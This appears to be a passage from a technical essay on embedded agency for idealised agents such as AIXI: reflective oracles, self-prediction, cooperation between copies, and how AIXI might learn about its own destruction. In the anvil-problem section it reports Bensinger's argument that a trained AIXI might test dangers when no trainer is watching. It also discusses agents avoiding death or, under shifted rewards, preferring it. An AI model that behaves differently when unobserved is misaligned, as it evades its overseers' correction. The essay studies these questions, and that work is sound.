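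More accurate probabilities for the two answers wouldn't help Bob, because he already has the right ones. He would need a model of how Omega chooses, and an exact one would include a model of Bob himself. An infra-Bayesian in his place can use a set that contains every way in which Omega might choose. The worst case of betting is then a loss, so it declines without having to model Omega at all. (Worlds in which several AIXIs must predict one another raise the same difficulty for agents with unlimited computing power.)

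A commenter on Gelb's essay doubts that the trouble comes from the learner being smaller than the world. Suppose a learner faces one of two functions, each of which takes a network of points. One returns the size of the largest group in which all points are linked to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are too hard for a small learner to compute in general, but it can tell which one it faces by asking about a network in which every point is linked to every other, where the answers are obvious. So a learner can identify a hypothesis whose consequences it mostly can't work out. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that a hypothesis space broad enough to specify without already knowing the answer is unlikely both to be learnable and to contain an exact description of the universe.

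The reply is convincing about the real universe, and it means that adding hypotheses would not solve the problem for an agent that has to act there. More hypotheses bring a small agent closer to AIXI, but AIXI's guarantees for action hold only under realizability, when the true environment is among its hypotheses. According to MIRI, nobody knows how well AIXI would do otherwise. Infra-Bayesianism offers a different standard for such an agent, the best reward that its partial knowledge can guarantee.

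## Predicting agents as powerful as oneself, and oneself

Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI can't predict a second AIXI. It considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than those probabilities, so its prior leaves out any world that contains another AIXI.

One can't fix this by adding the missing hypothesis. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, explains why. Suppose two agents play a game, and each has a list of policies the other might follow. If the second agent's policy is missing from the first agent's list, we can add it. But this changes the first agent's beliefs, and so perhaps its best policy, which may now be missing from the second agent's list. Adding that policy changes the second agent's beliefs in turn, and the process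 may never end. The lists therefore have to contain, from the start, the best policies of agents who use them.

### A liar paradox in rock-paper-scissors

MIRI compares the difficulty to the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true". If you map a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at your map and build the road somewhere else, any map you draw will be wrong.

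Rock-paper-scissors creates the same problem if both players try to win and can predict each other. If Anna is certain that Ben will play rock, she plays paper. If Ben foresees this, he plays scissors, so Anna was wrong about him. None of the nine pairs of moves is stable, because each player's move would have to beat the other's. Simulation doesn't help, because if Anna's program runs Ben's to predict its move, and Ben's program runs Anna's, neither ever chooses a move.

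Game theorists escape the paradox with a Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses each move with probability 1/3. Each can then be right about the other's probabilities without being able to exploit them. But the equilibrium assumes the players' beliefs and doesn't explain how players who start out ignorant of each other could learn to play this way.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games in which everyone sees everyone's moves. They proved that Bayesian players eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. This leaves the grain-of-truth problem, which is to find a large set of policies that also contains the best replies of players who are unsure which policies in the set they face.

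*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, August 2025) describes a small solution that Kalai and Lehrer found for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a better result in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The solution is a set of policies that each cooperate until some round, or forever, but switch to permanent defection once either player has defected. After a defection, every policy in the set keeps defecting, so the best reply is to defect too. Before one, a player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever. All these replies are in the set, but a player who considers only these policies couldn't recognise an opponent who alternated between the two moves.

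Theorems by John Nachbar and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young suggested that no rich set would work, and 22 years passed before anyone found one that did.

### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

Turing studied programs that can consult an oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, such as whether a given program ever halts. Ordinarily this leads to a hierarchy. Programs with a halting oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs, and programs with a stronger oracle can answer questions about programs with a halting oracle. But no program can answer all such questions about programs of its own kind. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

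A question to the oracle consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$. It asks whether $T$, when run on $x$ with access to the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. Let $\lambda(1)$ and $\lambda(0)$ be the probabilities that $T$ outputs 1 and 0. They may add up to less than one, since $T$ may never stop. The oracle is reflective if for every $T$ and $x$ there is a number $q$ with

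$$\lambda(1)\;\le\;q\;\le\;1-\lambda(0)$$

such that the oracle always answers yes when $p<q$ and always answers no when $p>q$. When $p=q$ exactly, it may answer at random, with any probability of a yes. If $T$ always stops, $q$ has to equal the true probability of a 1. If $T$ has a 20% chance of never stopping, the oracle can divide that 20% between 1 and 0 as it likes.

The simplest problem case is a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. It can ask this because a program can obtain its own source code. Let $q$ be the probability that it outputs 1. If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0, so $q$ would have to be 0. If $q$ were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1, so $q$ would have to be 1. Therefore $q$ must be exactly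 1/2. Since the program outputs 1 only when the oracle answers no, the oracle is consistent if and only if it answers this query by flipping a fair coin.

The coin may be biased for other programs. If a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, the same reasoning gives $q=0.3$, so the oracle has to answer yes 70% of the time.

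Suppose instead that the program queries the oracle about itself with a threshold of one half, then does what the oracle predicts. The oracle could always answer yes, always answer no or flip a fair coin, and it would be right in each case. So there are many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about programs like this one. Agents that rely on different oracles may therefore mispredict each other.

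Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist but didn't construct one, and it was unclear how far from computable they had to be. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that at least one is limit-computable.

### Reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI considers every environment that a program can generate with access to a reflective oracle. It can learn these programs' probabilities by asking the oracle, without running the programs. It asks whether a probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find the probability to within a thousandth.

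The agent also needs the oracle to choose an action, because ordinary AIXI can't detect when two actions have exactly the same value. Suppose that actions $a$ and $b$ have values $V(a)$ and $V(b)$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\,\bigl[V(a)-V(b)+1\bigr]$$

and asks whether this probability is above one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent chooses $a$. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2. The oracle may then answer at random, which does no harm because either action would do. The agent's policy is therefore itself a program with access to the oracle, and a world that contains a second reflective AIXI is among its hypotheses.

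Ties also explain how these agents randomise, which a reward-maximiser never strictly needs to do. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. When a reflective AIXI values both sides equally, the oracle's random answer decides which side it shows, and the oracle's probabilities have to fit what both players predict. If the players care almost only about the current round, they show each side about half the time.

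Foster and Young's theorem seems to rule this out. Foster and Young added a small random amount to each reward, after which exact ties almost never occur. The players then stop randomising, so either they fail to predict each other or they pass up a chance to win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of games is countable, so it leaves out almost all such perturbations. They add that the oracle's freedom in handling programs that never stop gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the values exactly equal. This answers the theorem, but the answer depends on an arbitrary feature of the definition.

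One premise of Nachbar's theorem fails here. The theorem requires that for every randomising policy in the set, some deterministic policy in the set always picks moves that the randomising one had a reasonable chance of making. Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy that contradicts each program in turn, one per round, so every deterministic policy in the set eventually makes a move this policy would never make.

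### What the two papers proved

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) were the first to solve the grain-of-truth problem for a rich set of policies. They proved that when players use Thompson sampling in an unknown computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within any given margin of the best reply to the others approaches one. The game can be a single endless history rather than a series of repeated rounds, and each player can see something different. The players need not know how many others there are, or that there are any.

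The 2016 paper also suggested that players who simply maximise expected reward could meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in a known repeated game, but it didn't prove this or construct the required set of policies. Wyeth and colleagues proved it and constructed the set. They needed a policy $\zeta$ that belongs to the set and works as a forecast of any opponent in it. For every policy $\pi$ in the set, there must be a constant $c>0$ such that $\zeta$ gives every sequence of moves at least $c$ times the probability that $\pi$ gives it.

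An ordinary mixture of all the policies would have this property, but natural priors over programs add up to less than one, so the mixture isn't quite a policy. Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle to fill in the missing probability. To do this consistently, the program for $\zeta$ has to query the oracle about $\zeta$'s own forecasts after the oracle has completed them, which is another use of self-reference without contradiction.

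The greatest weakness of these results is that all the players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify as a model of people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. If a program does whatever the oracle predicts it will do, for example, three different forecasts would each come true, and the results assume that the players have already agreed on one of them, without explaining how.

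### Self-AIXI

An agent has some reason to predict itself if its opponents are predicting it. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces an agent that does this, Self-AIXI, for a different reason. AIXI searches through all its possible futures before each action, starting from scratch every time. More practical programs, such as the game-playing system MuZero, save some of this work by training a neural network to predict which move the search will choose. Self-AIXI goes further and predicts its own future actions instead of searching for them.

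It has a mixture $\xi$ of environments, which it updates on its percepts, and a separate mixture $\zeta$ of policies, which it updates on its own actions. After history $h$ it chooses

$$\arg\max_a\;Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's formula contains a maximum for every future step, but this one contains a maximum only for the present.

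Longer plans can still emerge. At first the agent can barely predict its own later actions. As it sees itself choosing actions that look good one step ahead, it learns to expect more such choices, so looking one step ahead then works like looking two steps ahead. Once it has learned to predict that behaviour, the effective horizon grows again.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's under certain conditions. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two.

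The theorem requires Self-AIXI to include its own policy among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues left the choice of a suitable set of policies to future work. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a set.

Another condition, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", has caused more trouble. It roughly requires that the agent's self-model not become much less reliable after the agent takes an action it wouldn't normally take. Wyeth thinks this essentially assumes the conclusion. He illustrates this with an example from Diffractor, in which an agent on an island wants to reach another island. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

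Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump in and swim, which is worth 1. Self-AIXI instead predicts what it would do in the water. If its self-model gives a 40% chance that it would swim, jumping in is worth 0.4, so it stays on the island and never finds out that it would have swum. Meulemans and colleagues show that the condition fails for mixtures based on Solomonoff's prior, so the theorem doesn't cover the most general version of Self-AIXI. They avoid the condition by having agents explicitly plan further ahead as time goes on.

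### Wyeth's unbounded embedded agent

In July 2025, Wyeth proposed an agent that combines self-prediction with a reflective oracle. It has a single mixture over whole histories of actions and percepts, which he calls reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction (rOSI). Like Self-AIXI, it looks only one step ahead. It follows action evidential decision theory (AEDT), picking the action after which it would expect the most reward, treating the action itself as evidence. The oracle ensures that the agent's own policy is among its hypotheses, unlike in joint AIXI, an earlier agent with a single mixture.

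Wyeth gives a reason to plan only one step ahead despite the swimmer example. He describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can corrupt its circuits and make it misbehave. AIXI assumes it can choose its future actions, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn from its record that it won't behave properly there. Wyeth suspects an inherent trade-off, because AIXI's assumption that it will follow its plans gets it off the island but also makes it return to the radioactive rooms.

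He hoped to prove that the agent does nearly as well as possible if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing actions this way. His post now has a note that the theorem is broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. He thinks the theorem might hold for specially chosen "cooperative" oracles, but probably not as he stated it.

Wyeth found that using a single mixture differs less from using Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures than one might expect. If all the mixtures use the same reflective oracle, each approach gives any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is part of the world, and Wyeth's agent can learn that it isn't.

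### Learning from one's own choices

Meulemans and colleagues independently arrived at a similar agent and worked out how several such agents would behave together. They call its hypotheses universes. A universe $\lambda$ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its percepts. Let $\rho$ be the mixture of all the universes. After history $h$, action $a$ and percept $e$, the weight of a universe becomes

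$$w(\lambda\mid h,a,e)=w(\lambda\mid h)\;\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)\;\lambda(e\mid h,a)}{\rho(a\mid h)\;\rho(e\mid h,a)}$$

AIXI's update has no counterpart to $\lambda(a\mid h)$, the probability that universe $\lambda$ gives the agent's action $a$ after history $h$. Different universes may give the action different probabilities, so an agent that includes this term in its update learns something about the world from what it chooses to do.

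This matters when the world contains similar agents, such as several AI systems built from the same model. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ as the logarithm of $w(\pi,\nu)/\bigl(w(\pi)\,w(\nu)\bigr)$. Suppose two policies are equally likely and the other agent is certainly a copy. Each pair of identical policies then has probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the policies were independent, so the link is one bit. An agent that uses such links predicts at least as well as one that ignores them, on average over universes weighted by the prior.

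In the main example, two agents with the same prior play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, so they have no reason to fear retaliation. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being its exact copy, and probability $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over policies.

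Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects in all of the first $k$ rounds if its opponent does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has weight $\alpha m_k$, because only one policy had to turn out that way. The independence hypothesis has weight $(1-\alpha)m_k^2$. The probability of facing a copy is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

Cooperating earns 2 instead of 1 against a copy, but one less than defecting against an independent player, whatever that player does. So the agent cooperates once it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy.

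Suppose that $\alpha$ is 10% and that $m_k$ halves with each of the first few rounds. After three mutual defections, each agent is 47% sure that the other is a copy, and after four it is 64% sure. They defect four times and then cooperate forever. But if a fifth of the prior were on policies that defect unconditionally, $m_k$ would never fall below 1/5. The agents would never be more than 36% sure, so they would defect forever.

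Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a large $\alpha$, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that Solomonoff's prior always links agents to their environments to some degree. But the proof doesn't determine how strong the link is in a particular game, and the outcome depends on its strength.

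The result also depends on the choice of decision theory. Neither agent can influence the other's current move, so cooperating is only evidence that a copy will cooperate. Causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, counts only an action's effects, so an agent that followed it would always defect, even with the same beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it allows this kind of cooperation, and partly because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

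### Embedded equilibria

A Nash equilibrium can't describe the cooperating copies, because it assumes that a player who defected would leave the other's move unchanged. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. An agent's beliefs may link its moves to those of others.

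If both agents always cooperate, correct predictions of actual play don't determine what they should believe would happen if one defected. Meulemans and colleagues start from beliefs in which both agents cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. However small $\varepsilon$ is, an agent that learned of its own defection would conclude that the other had defected too. Meulemans and colleagues keep this conclusion in the limit where $\varepsilon$ reaches zero, which makes cooperation the best choice. If all agents share the same beliefs about what would follow from each deviation, the result is called an embedded equilibrium rather than a subjective embedded equilibrium.

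Their main theorems assume that the true universe, including the agents themselves, has positive weight in every agent's prior. The agents' predictions of their percepts and of their own actions then converge to the truth. In repeated games where everyone sees every move, play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, and it approaches an embedded equilibrium if all the agents start from the same mixture. If the agents treat their policies as independent of one another, the theory reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's result about Nash equilibria.

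The conclusions are much weaker outside repeated games. An agent that sees itself as separate from its environment can also learn to cooperate with its copy, by coming to believe that the environment copies its moves. The agent is wrong about what causes what, but it makes the same predictions and gets the same reward as an agent that sees itself as part of its environment. Both kinds of agent have the same set of possible subjective equilibria.

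Any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective equilibrium for some beliefs. Those beliefs can work like AIXI's dogmatic prior. A grain of truth lets agents learn to predict what they and others will do, but it doesn't make them explore. Meulemans and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt methods such as Thompson sampling to their agents.

### A predictor inside its own hypotheses

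The theorems are only useful if some rich set of universes satisfies their main assumption. Universes generated by ordinary programs don't satisfy it, for the same reason that AIXI's hypotheses don't include AIXI itself. Meulemans and colleagues offer two solutions, an extension of reflective oracles to universes and a new device called the reflective universal inductor.

A reflective oracle answers questions about any program. The new oracle answers questions only about $\rho$, the mixture that the agents use to make their predictions. It reports whether $\rho$ gives the next bit of a history a probability above $p$. The programs in the mixture can themselves consult the oracle, so $\rho$ forecasts agents who forecast with $\rho$. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all these questions consistently. The two approaches compare as follows:

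| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of its answers | Any program that uses the oracle | The agents' shared mixture |
| Probability that a program never produces output | The oracle assigns it to possible outputs as it likes | Left out of the mixture |
| Agents' priors | Can differ | Must be the same |
| Planning | Can extend over an infinite future | Limited to a chosen number of steps, with self-prediction after that |

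The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's theory and avoids the arbitrary completions that the reply to Foster and Young relied on. But a program can query it only a limited number of times for each bit of output, and must fix that number before its first query, so the agents can't plan over an infinite future.

Both devices let an agent reason about its equals, and about itself, without giving up Bayes' rule. MIRI welcomed reflective oracles because they allow an agent to treat other agents like any other part of the environment. But such agents still need unlimited computing power, and Wyeth has come to agree that the theory of AIXI can't directly address limited computation. An agent as powerful as AIXI would have no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, so the theory offers little guidance on when to use one.

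Limit-computability doesn't make the solution usable on real machines either. A program can approximate a suitable reflective oracle by giving provisional answers and revising them. But if we stop it after a million steps, another program can run those same steps on a question about itself and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Running the approximation for longer will eventually correct that answer, but some other program can always run the longer approximation and contradict its answer in the same way. Two real agents with similar computing power can therefore still face the paradox of rock-paper-scissors.

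## Whether AIXI can learn that it is part of the world

AIXI can be wrong about itself even when no other agent is trying to predict it. Its formula assumes that it will choose all its future actions by the same calculation, whatever happens in its environment. Critics conclude that a robot controlled by AIXI might drop an anvil on its computer out of curiosity, since it wouldn't understand that the computer does its thinking. Defenders expect it to learn to avoid anvils much as children do.

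### The anvil problem

One of AIXI's hypotheses may simulate a whole physical world, including the robot and every chip in its computer, but the next action always comes from outside the simulation. If a simulated anvil crushes the simulated computer, AIXI can predict that the robot's arm will stop moving and its camera will show nothing, but it can't represent that it will no longer be choosing actions.

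In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argues that more data wouldn't teach AIXI that it is part of the world. His imaginary opponent Xia proposes a scanner that reports the state of the computer's transistors to AIXI. Bensinger accepts that AIXI would learn to predict the readings, but thinks it would still assume that damage to the transistors could never corrupt its memories. It might also expect smashing a dirty camera to give it a clearer view.

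However, AIXI doesn't need to understand death to avoid it, as long as it expects dangerous actions to bring low rewards. Xia therefore suggests training it with near misses, by lowering its reward whenever it approaches a cliff or lifts an anvil above its head. AIXI is extremely good at generalising, so after eight such dangers it should recognise a ninth.

Bensinger has three objections. AIXI would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, so it wouldn't fear a hazard they were likely to overlook. It would also notice that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near the button, and might test the cliff edge when nobody was watching. Finally, it would learn to fear small, temporary punishments instead of a permanent loss.

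This last difference can greatly affect when the robot jumps. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.5 per step, has 1,000 steps left, and has learned that it loses about 10 in total by going over an edge. If it expects to carry on afterwards, it will jump if it sees more than a 2% chance that the bottom yields 1 per step, which would add 500 to its total. If it knew that a fall onto bare rock would end all reward, it would need a probability above 50%.

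Xia's other suggestion is to give AIXI hypotheses in which the percepts stop. Bensinger replies that a program which prints everything AIXI has seen and then stops at the anvil will be longer than one that prints the same things and carries on. He compares this to someone who has several strange accidents while making toast but doesn't conclude that one more attempt will end the universe. AIXI's prior already includes stopping programs, though Bensinger discusses them as an addition, so the question is how much weight they get.

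Commenters pressed Bensinger on what AIXI could learn. One imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places that share their data. Whenever someone destroyed a machine, AIXI would find that it could no longer see or act there, which is good evidence about what losing the remaining machines would do. Another commenter pointed out that his children would have died from this kind of mistake if their parents hadn't watched them. Bensinger agreed that the key question is whether AIXI ever learns to avoid such mistakes. He wrote that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI could eventually develop a concept of death.

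### A trade that AIXI can't make

Soares illustrated a related failure with a game in Botworld, a simulated grid world in which robots carry computers that other robots can inspect. The game uses AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle because it limits the length and running time of the programs it considers.

There are two cells and five steps. A robot called Rob, which runs AIXI*tl*, starts in the left cell with an item worth $1. A robot called Omega waits in the right cell with an item worth $100. The player's score is the value of whatever the robots in the left cell are carrying at the end. Omega is willing to trade, but only if Rob has visibly committed itself. Omega can't simulate Rob's enormous program, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's computer. They must contain a short program that will make Rob drop its item on the next turn and do nothing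 else. Rob can win as follows:

1. It moves to the right cell, where Omega can inspect it.
2. It rewrites its first eight registers with the program that Omega wants to see.
3. It drops its $1 item, and Omega drops the $100 item.
4. It picks up the $100 item.
5. It returns to the left cell.

A short program written for this game wins every time, but AIXI*tl* never wins, even if it can practise forever. It controls only the register that holds its output, and no output would change the other registers.

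The game refutes the idea that AIXI*tl* would remain the best agent of its size and speed once it was inside the world. It doesn't show that AIXI*tl* has false beliefs. AIXI*tl* could learn exactly what Omega wants and still be unable to provide it, and Soares said in the discussion that he wasn't claiming its updating rule was unable to learn such facts. An AIXI*tl* outside Botworld, asked to design Rob's program, could write the one that wins.

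One could let AIXI*tl*'s output modify its own program, but AIXI*tl* would probably overwrite itself with something useless before it had learned what it was doing. A commenter suggested a safer method: AIXI*tl* outputs a program, and the computer saves a backup of AIXI*tl*, runs the program and then restores the backup. Since Omega ignores the registers after the eighth, the computer could store the backup there, and Rob could probably win. So the result depends on which parts of the computer the designers let AIXI*tl* control.

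Wyeth makes a similar argument about Soares's Heating Up game, in which a box destroys its prizes if the agent gets too hot from thinking. An approximation of AIXI that controlled which computations it ran would learn which ones produced heat. One without that control would still learn to predict the heat, but the game would be rather unfair to it. Wyeth finds it more troubling if the heat makes the agent take actions it didn't choose, because AIXI plans its actions and never predicts them.

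### What AIXI could learn from brain surgery

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI wouldn't drop the anvil. For much of history people believed they had immaterial souls, and most of them took care of their bodies anyway. People feel pain, though, and those who can't feel it often injure themselves severely. Designers could give AIXI a similar signal by connecting damage sensors to its reward, and it would learn to avoid whatever set them off long before it understood why.

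Pain still gives no warning of a sudden, unfamiliar danger. To avoid an anvil the first time, AIXI would have to infer from milder damage what the anvil would do. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether it could, until they realised they were completing AIXI's definition in different ways. The formula determines what AIXI does after a history of its own choices, but does not specify what it does after an action it would not have chosen.

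Suppose AIXI chooses to reach left, but engineers have put an electrode in its computer that makes the arm reach right, and the camera shows this. In the simplest completion, AIXI records "right" as its action, which fits what it saw. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend, whose bad choices are no reason to revise your view of how the game works.

In the other completion, AIXI ignores the recorded action and recalculates what it would have chosen, given everything it had perceived. It concludes that it chose left and saw the arm go right, so it now has something to explain. Let $\mu$ be the world outside its computer, and let $f$ give the probability that interference turns an intended action $a_i$ into an actual action $a'_i$, given what has happened so far. AIXI can then treat the world and the interference as a single environment:

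$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\,e_{<i})$$

The sum runs over all the actions that interference might substitute for the intended ones. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, so is $\mu_f$, which makes it an ordinary member of AIXI's hypothesis space. Wyeth proved that an agent that recalculates its actions and is subject to the interference receives any given percepts with the same probability as an undisturbed AIXI in $\mu_f$. Wyeth now calls this agent hardened AIXI, after the radiation hardening of electronics.

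The answer to the anvil problem is then for engineers to tamper harmlessly with the robot's computer while it watches, before they give it powerful limbs. The robot learns which physical changes to the computer alter what its body does. From this it can easily extrapolate that crushing the computer would alter everything permanently, perhaps leaving it with zero reward forever, so it avoids anvils. It can reach this conclusion without believing that its choices depend on the computer.

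This approach answers Bensinger's objections better than training with a punishment button does, because AIXI learns about physics instead of the trainers' habits. But the theorem covers only the effects of interference. The inference from harmless tampering to the danger of a falling anvil is informal, and it depends on careful engineers and on AIXI giving enough weight to the right extrapolation. A real machine would also only approximate the choices that hardened AIXI recalculates. If it later got a faster computer, it might mistake its own earlier errors for interference, though Wyeth has not been able to prove that it would.

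Hardened AIXI also differs from agents that predict their own actions, such as Self-AIXI. If faulty wiring always swaps two actions, hardened AIXI learns to choose the wrong one so that the right one is carried out. The self-predicting agent that Wyeth proposed in July 2025 chooses the action it rates as better if carried out, and the wiring swaps it for the other. It does better when the interference is occasional, because it can account for its own unreliability without modification.

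### Predicting actions and percepts by the same laws

Many researchers took it for granted that AIXI could not work as an embedded agent, but Wyeth and Hutter could find no solid proof. In May 2025 they published an analysis of what may be the most obvious repair, joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior $M$ to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. The same short program can then generate both, as a simulation of a world containing the robot would. If $h$ is the history so far, joint AIXI predicts the next percept with

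$$M(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{M(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{M(h\,a_t)}$$

and uses these predictions to plan ahead, as AIXI does. Hypotheses gain or lose weight according to how well they predicted its actions as well as its percepts.

No hypothesis can predict all of the agent's actions, because the agent is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything about these actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

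In their simple test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Adapting a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they show that for some sequences of actions joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. However long it has watched the environment copy its actions, at some later steps it will give the correct percept a probability well below one. Its total log loss grows without limit, whereas AIXI's usual mixture, which takes the actions as given, loses only a fixed number of bits in the same environment.

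Joint AIXI avoids this problem if it rescales its probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to one. Its probability for the correct percept then approaches one in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the adversary chooses. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is still open. They also have no result on how quickly the rescaled version learns.

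Together, the two results imply that, in the original failure, most of the probability the correct percept lacks is not assigned to any percept. It belongs to programs that have stopped producing output. If joint AIXI kept expecting the wrong percept in the copying environment, rescaling would not help, because it would increase the wrong percept's probability along with the correct one's.

Neither result shows how joint AIXI would behave if run. The adversary picks actions to defeat the predictor, and the sequences that do so are not computable. Joint AIXI would pick actions to get reward, and Wyeth and Hutter stress that it may never produce such a sequence. In the copying environment, the best policy is to output 1 every time, which is very easy to predict. It is therefore unknown whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. Adding a reflective oracle avoids the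 problem, because the agent's own policy is then among its hypotheses.

Wyeth and Hutter also mention a compromise in which an agent would use the same joint hypotheses but adjust their weights only according to how well they predicted its percepts. Its loss would never exceed that of AIXI's usual mixture by more than a fixed number of bits, even against an adversary. Under each hypothesis, an action could still be evidence about the percept that follows, but the agent's choices would no longer affect the hypotheses' weights.

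### Death or ignorance

Joint AIXI's missing probability could be a fear of dying or just a gap in its predictions. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, developed the view that it is the agent's estimate of its own chance of death. If environment $\nu$ gives probability $\nu(e\mid h,a)$ to percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$, then the chance of dying at that step is

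$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a)$$

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that an agent which maximises expected reward treats the chance that its percepts will stop exactly like the chance of entering a state with zero reward forever. AIXI can therefore avoid death without an explicit concept of it, as long as it expects that its percepts may stop.

Whether AIXI tries to avoid death depends on the scale of its rewards, because death counts as a reward of 0. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no outcome is worse than death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, death becomes the best available outcome, since an agent that was earning 0.5 per step now earns −0.5 and can improve on that by dying. Adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference to an agent with an endless future, but here it does, because the value of death stays at 0. Martin and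 colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, though they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

They also found a limit to what AIXI can learn about death. Suppose AIXI faces a 10% chance of dying every day, and initially considers this hypothesis as likely as an otherwise identical one with no danger. Each day it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, so after 50 days it assigns only a 0.5% chance to ever having been in danger. It can never observe its own death, the only event that would raise those odds, so in the long run its estimate of the danger on the path it takes goes to zero.

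AIXI may keep predicting that actions it has never tried are dangerous. For example, if it can either take a perfectly safe action or jump off a cliff, and it always takes the safe action, it gets no evidence about jumping and may keep predicting that a jump would kill it. So Bensinger is right that AIXI cannot learn about death by dying, but wrong if he means that it cannot represent death at all. Its predictions about an anvil depend on its prior and on how it generalises from its other observations.

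All this assumes that missing probability means death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Wyeth and Hutter interpret it as ignorance instead. When a hypothesis stops making predictions, its probability could belong to any continuation, so the agent's beliefs correspond to a set of probability distributions. They consider an agent that judges each policy by its worst expected result over this set, as in infra-Bayesianism. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, so the agent behaves exactly as if missing probability meant death.

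If rewards are always positive, the two readings can lead to opposite choices. In their earlier example, action 1 safely pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but ends the interaction half the time. When silence means death, the agent prefers action 1. When silence means ignorance, the agent assumes that it will always receive at least 1, the lowest reward in this environment. With the same weights of $2^{-t}$ as before, action 2 then guarantees as much as a lifetime of action 1, plus an expected bonus for the cycles before the silence:

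$$1+\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac{4}{3}$$

This agent prefers action 2. It is pessimistic about what it will receive, but it never considers that it might receive nothing.

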